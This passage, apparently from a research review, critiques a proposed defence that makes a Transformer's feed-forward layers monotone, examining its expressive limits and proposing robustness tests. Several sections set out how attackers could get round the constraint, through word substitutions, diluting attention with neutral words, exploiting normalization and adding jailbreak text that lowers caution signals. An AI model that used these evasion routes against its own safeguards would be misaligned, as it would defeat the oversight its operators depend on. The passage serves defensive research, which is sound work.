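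The study does not show whether the feed-forward layers were monotone, because whether a layer pushes towards a word does not determine how its output changes with its input. For example, if a coordinate has the value 3, the function $g(s) = 10 - s$ adds 7 to it, but adds less as $s$ rises, so $g$ is not monotone. The function $g(s) = s - 10$ subtracts 7 and is monotone. To test for monotonicity, Rana would have had to change the layer's input and measure how its output responded.

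Some of the results match the failure that Cooper and colleagues want to prevent, in which an added restriction makes a model less restrained. The model's most likely answer broke the rule on 624 prompts. The instruction had made the forbidden word more likely on 27% of these, compared with 13% of the prompts where the model obeyed. Monotone feed-forward layers might not prevent this, because naming "Paris" in the instruction can raise the value for "Paris" in the hidden state, and a monotone layer would preserve or amplify that rise. The study covers one model, one-word answers and no attackers, so it is better evidence about how instructions fail than about which defence would work.

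### Changes in every direction

Even with perfectly chosen directions, most word replacements would not move the hidden state straight up or down. Each replacement can raise some semantic coordinates and lower others. As a rough guide, suppose that each of the $p$ coordinates is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest. The chance that they all move the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^p = 2^{1-p},$$

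which is 50% for two coordinates but about 1 in 33,000 for 16. Real coordinates are probably correlated, so the true chance would be higher. In all other cases the two states are not comparable and the constraint does not apply.

Using fewer coordinates makes more pairs comparable but leaves more of the hidden state outside $A$. In the earlier example with two coordinates, severity was the sum of the first and third entries. An attacker who changes the hidden state from (4, 2, −1) to (7, 2, −4) leaves both semantic coordinates at (3, 2). The monotone layer adds the same update to both states, so they still differ by (3, 0, −3) afterward. Attention in the next block can respond to the first entry alone, which the attacker raised from 4 to 7.

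Because attention averages over words, adding words can also lower the result. If it gives equal weight to two words with severities of 6 and 0, the average is 3. An attacker who inserts two neutral words with a severity of 0 lowers the average to 1.5. The histogram features in malware detectors have the same weakness.

### Normalization

Normalization can fail to preserve an order even when the attacker's change only raises entries of a hidden state, because raising one entry shrinks the others. T5's version leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45).

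This can defeat a monotone layer that comes next. Let $A$ be the identity matrix and let $g(s) = (0,\, 4s_2)$, which has no negative weights. If the model normalizes the hidden state before applying $g$ and then adds the result to the original state, as in the standard T5 arrangement, the full step gives:

| Hidden state | After normalization | Output of $g$ | Final hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
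| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 5) |
| (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | (0, 1.79) | (3, 2.79) |

If the coordinates stood for severity and the need for supervision, increasing the severity of a risk would have reduced the need for supervision from 5 to 2.79. The step as a whole does not preserve the order, even though every weight in $g$ satisfies the constraint.

The effect is much smaller in a long vector. If all 512 entries of a T5-small hidden state were 1 and one of them rose to 3, the others would fall by less than 1%. That entry would have to reach about 39 to halve the rest. However, trained models sometimes use normalization to shrink many values by raising one. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a unit in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. When the researchers raised its activation, the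 normalization step divided by a much larger number, which squeezed all the scores together and made the model less certain. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean, but it rescales the entries in much the same way. An attacker who found such a unit could weaken many features at once by raising its activation.

The constraint may still be useful in practice despite these gaps. Constraining part of a malware detector made it much more robust in one case and easier to attack in another, so only experiments can show which happens in a Transformer.

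### Testing the chosen directions

A first test of directions derived from probes is to use them to rank prompts the probes have not seen, especially ones containing "not", "few" and "without". A direction that tracks caution should place "Do not give any instructions" above "Do not give any detailed instructions". Researchers would need to repeat the test after fine-tuning, because $A$ stays fixed while the hidden states change.

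The directions that rank ordinary prompts well may not be the ones attackers move along. To find out, researchers could take the replacements that HotFlip made in the unconstrained baseline and measure how each one changed the hidden state. If $A$ has 16 directions out of 512, a random change has on average about 3% of its squared length along them. A much larger share for successful attacks would suggest that the directions matter to the attack. A stronger test would remove that part of the change and let the model continue. If the loss then returned to nearly its value before the attack, the attack must have worked through the chosen directions.

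If preserving order explains the monotone model's robustness, its advantage over the baseline should be greatest when the original and attacked states are comparable, meaning that the replacement moves every coordinate in the same direction. An equally large advantage for other replacements would suggest a different cause, such as narrower layers.

For jailbreaks, it matters most whether the added text raises or lowers the value for danger or caution. Researchers could test this by adding known jailbreak text to harmful requests and measuring how the value changes before the first monotone layer. If it usually falls, the attacker has already moved the input down the order, and the constraint allows the layer to pass the lower value on.

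The easiest control is to replace $A$ with random directions and retrain the model. The layers would still preserve order, but along directions with no meaning. If HotFlip's success rate still fell from 63% to about 19%, the robustness could not come from preserving the order of severity, caution or any other meaning.

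## Whether the cost stays small: expressive power, training and scale

Cooper and colleagues call the loss in summary quality modest and predictable because it was about 3% on both of their news datasets. They also call monotonicity a scalable design choice, but both datasets test summarization in the same small model. The constraint could reduce quality more on other tasks or in larger models, either because no monotone layer can represent what the model needs or because training fails to find one that does.

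### What ReLU rules out

A network with non-negative weights and the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, can compute only convex functions. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute non-convex functions.

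Many monotone functions are not convex. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of $\sqrt{x}$, which rises steeply and then levels off. Every such network misses it by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose that a network $N$ is never wrong by more than $c$. Then $N(0) \le c$ and $N(1) \le 1 + c$, and convexity gives

$$N(\tfrac14) \le \tfrac34 N(0) + \tfrac14 N(1) \le \tfrac14 + c.$$

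But $\sqrt{1/4} = 1/2$, so $N(\tfrac14)$ must be at least $\tfrac12 - c$. Both can hold only if $c \ge 1/8$.

These networks miss some convex functions too. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, proved that they cannot compute or even approximate the maximum of several numbers. In a non-negative ReLU network, raising one input can increase the effect of raising another but never reduce it. The maximum of two inputs breaks this rule, because raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when $x_2 = 0$ and nothing when $x_2 = 1$.

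An OR gate has the same pattern. If either of two warnings justifies full caution, the second adds nothing once the first is present. An ordinary ReLU layer can compute OR as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which is monotone but uses negative weights. A ReLU layer with non-negative weights can compute AND, as $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but not OR. If Cooper and colleagues kept T5's ReLU, their layers cannot compute OR, one of the two gates in their analogy with monotone Boolean circuits. The Transformer as a whole can still compute non-convex functions, because attention and normalization are not convex.

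### Networks that can represent any monotone function

Cooper and colleagues write that non-negative networks with any non-decreasing activation are universal approximators of continuous monotone functions, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any such function as closely as desired on a bounded range of inputs. This claim is false for ReLU. They cite a theorem by Daniels and Velikova (2010). Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) explain in *Overestimation learning with guarantees* that the theorem's proof uses a threshold activation, which jumps from 0 to 1, and as many hidden layers as there are inputs. With 16 semantic coordinates, this construction would put 16 hidden layers inside each feed-forward layer, compared with one in T5.

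Mikulincer and Reichman reduced the required depth to three hidden layers and an output layer, however many inputs there are. Their network fits any set of points whose labels never decrease as the inputs increase. For each point, the first two layers check whether the input is at least as high as the point in every coordinate. The third layer finds the highest label among the points that pass this check, and the output layer adds up the steps between successive labels to reach it. To approximate a continuous monotone function, they fit the network to the function's values on a fine grid of points.

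The grid makes the network enormous. For a function of 16 inputs between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, the formula gives about $8 \times 10^{26}$ neurons for an error of 0.1. Unconstrained networks can also need huge sizes for arbitrary functions, so this number alone does not show how much monotonicity adds. A fairer comparison is the size needed to fit $n$ points that each lie above the last and have different labels. A monotone threshold network needs about $n$ units in its first layer, while an unconstrained network can do it with on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ units in total.

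Gradient-based training cannot use a true threshold, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers are also enough with activations that training can use, provided that successive layers flatten out on alternating sides. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, and its reflection, $\min(0, z)$, is flat for positive ones. One unit of each kind gives an approximate step:

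$$\max\big(0,\; \min(0,\; \alpha x - 0.5) + 1\big).$$

The table works this out for $\alpha = 10$.

| $x$ | $\min(0,\, 10x - 0.5)$ | After adding 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inner unit stops the output from rising above 1, and the outer unit stops it from falling below 0. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from −0.05 to 0.05. With $\alpha = 1000$, it does so between −0.0005 and 0.0005. All the weights are positive, so the network is monotone, but near the step a tiny change in the input changes the output a lot. Like ordinary networks, monotone networks use steep slopes to make sharp distinctions, and an attacker can exploit those slopes in the same way.

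### What a single feed-forward layer can represent

A feed-forward layer with one hidden layer cannot represent every monotone function, whatever its activation. Suppose that the output should be 1 when severity and the need for supervision both reach 1, and 0 otherwise. It should then be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). A hidden unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ receives $w_1 + w_2$ at (1, 1), $2w_1$ at (2, 0) and $2w_2$ at (0, 2), plus the same bias each time. The larger of $2w_1$ and $2w_2$ is at least $w_1 + w_2$, so one of the two lopsided points activates the unit at least as strongly as (1, 1) does. Adding up all the units gives

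$$[N(2,0) - N(0,0)] + [N(0,2) - N(0,0)] \;\ge\; N(1,1) - N(0,0).$$

The target has 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the layer must be wrong by at least 1/4 at one of the four points.

This argument adapts one that Mikulincer and Reichman make for threshold units. Their version leaves out the point (0, 0), so it works only if the output has no bias. With a bias of −1, two units that switch on at $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_2 \ge 1$ fit the other three points exactly.

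The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ also gives the right value at all four points. Alavi and colleagues use the minimum in a universal monotone network. Each branch of the network takes the largest of several non-negatively weighted sums, and the network then takes the smallest of the branches' results.

Stacking layers also helps, and T5-small's encoder has six feed-forward layers. But Cooper and colleagues' layer returns $s + g(s)$, so raising a semantic coordinate by 1 raises the same coordinate of the output by at least 1. Leaving aside attention and normalization, this holds for any number of stacked layers, so no stack can turn a coordinate into a step function or make it level off. A stack can only write the step into another coordinate that was unused at the start, and there may be few of those if $p$ is small. The universality theorems apply to $g$ alone, not to the whole layer.

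### Negated inputs and the size of circuits

Some useful functions rise and then fall, and no monotone network can represent them directly. The standard remedy is to supply both $x$ and $-x$ as inputs. For example, $-|x|$ peaks at zero but equals $\min(x, -x)$, which never falls when either argument rises. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) describes the same trick in electrical circuits that compute like neural networks. Circuits made only of monotone elements cannot approximate every function, so engineers supply each input voltage twice, with one copy inverted.

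The trick works because monotonicity no longer constrains how the output depends on $x$. Raising $x$ from 1 to 2 changes the pair $(x, -x)$ from (1, −1) to (2, −2). One entry rises and the other falls, so monotonicity places no condition on how the two outputs compare. The rows of Cooper and colleagues' matrix $A$ must be linearly independent, so it cannot contain a direction and its exact opposite. But attention could write "dangerous" along one direction and "not dangerous" along another. The feed-forward layers could then represent any function of danger, and the constraint would no longer stop an increase in danger from reducing caution. In the circuit analogy, negated inputs restore expressive power but remove protection for the negated features.

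Without negated inputs, a circuit may need far more gates even when the function itself is monotone. Consider whether $n$ workers can each be given a different one of $n$ jobs that they are qualified for. An extra qualification cannot turn a yes into a no, so the function is monotone. Circuits that also allow NOT gates can compute it with a number of gates that grows as a fixed power of $n$. Razborov proved in 1985 that circuits with only AND and OR gates need at least $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (2025) raised this to an exponential bound, $2^{n^{\Omega(1)}}$. Tardos had already found an exponential gap for a different function in 1988.

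The gap exists even for functions that need only short computations. The 2025 paper also constructs monotone functions that ordinary circuits of constant depth can compute with polynomially many gates, but that monotone circuits of any depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute. This is relevant to feed-forward layers, which are shallow.

Mikulincer and Reichman extended Tardos's result to neural networks. They describe a monotone function of $d$ inputs that unconstrained threshold networks can approximate to any fixed accuracy with polynomially many neurons. Networks with non-negative weights need exponentially many neurons to approximate it even to within 1/2. The proof works by replacing each non-negative threshold unit with a modest number of AND and OR gates, so a small monotone network would yield a small monotone circuit. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*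 (2024) proves exponential lower bounds for monotone networks whose units take maxima.

Cooper and colleagues write that banning negation inside a circuit "does not eliminate expressive power". This is true when negated inputs are available. Any circuit can then compute each intermediate value alongside its opposite, which leaves negation only at the inputs and roughly doubles the number of gates. Without negated inputs, a circuit can need exponentially more gates.

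These bounds describe worst cases, and nobody has shown that summarizing an article or answering a question involves such a function. They also don't apply to a Transformer with unconstrained attention, because every block can introduce new negations. The bounds rule out the general claim that monotonicity has only a small downside, but they don't predict how large the downside is for language.

### Training difficulties and remedies

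Even when a suitable monotone function exists, training may not find it. Cooper and colleagues' monotone model began fine-tuning with a loss of 4.97, compared with 2.94 for the baseline. Its loss fell to 3.05 in two epochs and then improved slowly. They attribute the remaining gap to the reduced expressivity of the constrained weights. The gap could also come from unfinished training, since the monotone layers had lost their pretrained weights. Training both models for much longer would help to separate these explanations, because the gap should close only if unfinished training caused it.

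Saturating activations restore expressive power but slow training. The slope of tanh, for example, falls from 1 at zero to 0.07 at 2 and 0.0002 at 5. Non-negative weights make this worse because they easily push units into the region where the slope is close to zero. Cooper and colleagues credit these small slopes with weakening the gradients that the HotFlip attack uses, but training gradients pass through the same units and are weakened too.

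Sartor and colleagues' remedy is to let weights keep either sign and choose the activation to match. Their layer computes

$$W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ holds the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. Take ReLU and a weight of −2. At $x = -3$, the contribution is $-2 \times 3 = -6$, and at $x = 3$ it is 0, so it rises with $x$ even though the weight is negative. Standard initialization works without changes, and training can pick the side on which each connection flattens out.

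They compared this design with a plain network of non-negative weights and sigmoid activations. Accuracy at predicting heart disease rose from 89% to 94%, and the mean squared error in predicting cars' fuel economy fell from 10.31 to 7.34. Accuracy at predicting reoffending and loan defaults rose by only 0.2 percentage points. A poor training method can therefore account for a noticeable part of the apparent loss of performance from monotonicity, though not on every task. Like Nolte and colleagues' design, this one could serve as $g$ in Cooper and colleagues' layer.

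An older remedy, from *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Gao and Pajic, 2020), combined non-negative weights with both ReLU and its reflection. It also added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, to "soften" the constraint during training. The networks learned accurate models of biological and chemical systems, but monotonicity was no longer guaranteed and held at most test points but not all.

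### Splitting a network into two monotone parts

A designer can recover all the lost expressive power by subtracting one monotone network from another. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, show how to rewrite any trained ReLU network $f$ as $g - h$, where $g$ and $h$ are both monotone and convex. The method uses the identity

$$\max(0,\, a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

The hidden unit from the earlier malware example, $\max(0,\, 3x_1 - 2x_2)$, takes a suspicious feature $x_1$ and a harmless feature $x_2$ as inputs. It equals $g - h$, where $g = \max(3x_1, 2x_2)$ and $h = 2x_2$.

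| | Suspicious feature only, (1, 0) | Harmless feature added, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 3 | 3 |
| $h$ | 0 | 2 |
| $f = g - h$ | 3 | 1 |

When the attacker adds the harmless feature, neither monotone network's output falls, but their difference does because $h$, the network being subtracted, rises. Every ReLU network can be written as a difference of monotone networks, so requiring this form excludes none of them. The model is therefore as expressive as an unconstrained network and has the same weaknesses.

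Zimmermann and Loho use the split to explain image classifiers' decisions, not to defend the classifiers against attacks. They found that activations tend to explode in deep networks when nothing cancels inside either part, which suggests that cancellation also helps keep activations small in ordinary networks. To control the growth, they shift both parts by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged, or scale both parts down.

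A difference can keep some protection if $h$ uses only inputs that an attacker cannot raise. Malware detectors may have a few such inputs. But in a language model, attention mixes information from every token it can access, so an attacker who controls part of the text can probably influence almost every hidden-state value.

### Costs measured outside security

Credit scoring models are often required to be monotone, so that a larger balance or a longer delay in payment does not lower a borrower's risk score. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, built a monotone network that processes a borrower's history step by step. On synthetic data, it predicted about as well as unconstrained networks, and Tan estimates that the constraint lowered AUC by less than 0.0017. But the true risk in these data was monotone by design, so the result shows only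 that the constraint does little harm to prediction when it is correct.

Tan also tested which statistics the network could reproduce. It matched averages that give more weight to recent months almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.996. It did worse on the longest run of high values (0.924), the lowest value so far (0.829) and a statistic about an early part of the history (0.628). All of these statistics are monotone, and one purpose-built monotone component repaired each failure, so the limit came from the particular architecture rather than the constraint, much as with a single feed-forward layer.

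Tan argues that comparing constrained and unconstrained models measures the wrong thing in credit scoring, because many lenders already use monotone models. This objection does not apply to language models, because an ordinary T5 is not monotone, so the unconstrained baseline is the model a developer would be replacing.

A second study, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026), used five real datasets. The learned monotone features added nothing when the final model could also use a large set of unrestricted features. They helped most when rules allowed only a few auditable summaries, but even then recovered only about 5% of the accuracy lost to those rules. The rules restrict more than the direction of a feature's effect, so the remaining loss can't be attributed to monotonicity alone.

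Another result in the same study is more encouraging for Cooper and colleagues' division between free attention and constrained feed-forward layers. Tan trained models on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from a crisis. Giving the final model two economic indicators as ordinary inputs made it worse. Letting the indicators adjust how the monotone network weighted a borrower's history raised AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. The score could respond to the economy in any direction while staying monotone in the borrower's record. But the guarantee covered the whole path from that record to the score, which it does not in the monotone T5.

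Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, studied networks that have a learnable curve on each connection. On synthetic monotone functions of six inputs, the constrained version had a mean squared error of 0.05, while the ordinary version had one of 16,063. The true values lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The ordinary network had therefore failed completely, which makes it a poor baseline for judging the constraint's benefit. On real data, they compared their design mainly with other monotone networks, which cannot show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

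They also prove a limit on how many extra features a monotone network needs. Suppose that a network turns each example into $N$ features, and that examples with similar meanings form separate round clusters. A monotone network can keep the same examples together with at most $2N$ features. The proof splits each feature that is not monotone into a rising and a falling part, which adds one feature each time. If 20 of 32 features were not monotone, 52 would be enough. The theorem does not limit the number of neurons needed to compute those features. It also covers only the grouping of examples. A later monotone layer could not recover an original feature from its two parts, because that takes a subtraction.

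Together, these studies make it plausible that monotonicity constraints reduce performance only slightly when the target is monotone. They give little reason to expect the same for text, where the direction of an inference changes with context. In some tests, malware detectors with these constraints lost far more performance.

### What a scaling test would need

As of early December 2026, only one monotone language model seems to have been published, and it is no larger than T5-small. Cooper and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The closest other work is Zhang and Alanwar's output layer for quantity words, which leaves the rest of the model unconstrained.

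A scaling test would train matched pairs of models at several sizes, for example 60 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. Apart from the learning rate, the two models in a pair should differ only in whether the weights inside $g$ may be negative. The T5-small experiment lacked this control. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each model, because a rate that works well for ordinary weights may work badly for positive ones.

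The number of semantic coordinates, $p$, should grow with the size of the hidden state. If $p$ stayed at 16 while the hidden state grew from 512 to 4,096 entries, the feed-forward layers would read 0.4% of its dimensions instead of 3%, and that alone might lower quality.

Training from scratch raises another problem, because linear probes need a trained model to supply the directions in $A$. Researchers could instead use the identity matrix or take directions from an ordinary model trained first. Many recent models also have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two computed values. If one value is negative, the product falls as the other rises, so non-negative weights do not make these layers monotone. The gate would need the same replacement in the unconstrained comparison model, or the test would confuse performance lost by removing the gate with performance lost to monotonicity.

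The most useful measure of the constraint's drawback would be the extra compute a monotone model needs to reach the same loss as an unconstrained one. A small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, going from 2.54 to 2.21, the gap between the two T5-small models, would take about 16 times as much compute. Researchers should attack the two models at equal clean loss and give the attacker the same search budget for each. If the extra compute grew with model size, the constraint would probably compare poorly on compute with adversarial training, which needed very little in Howe and colleagues' spam test.
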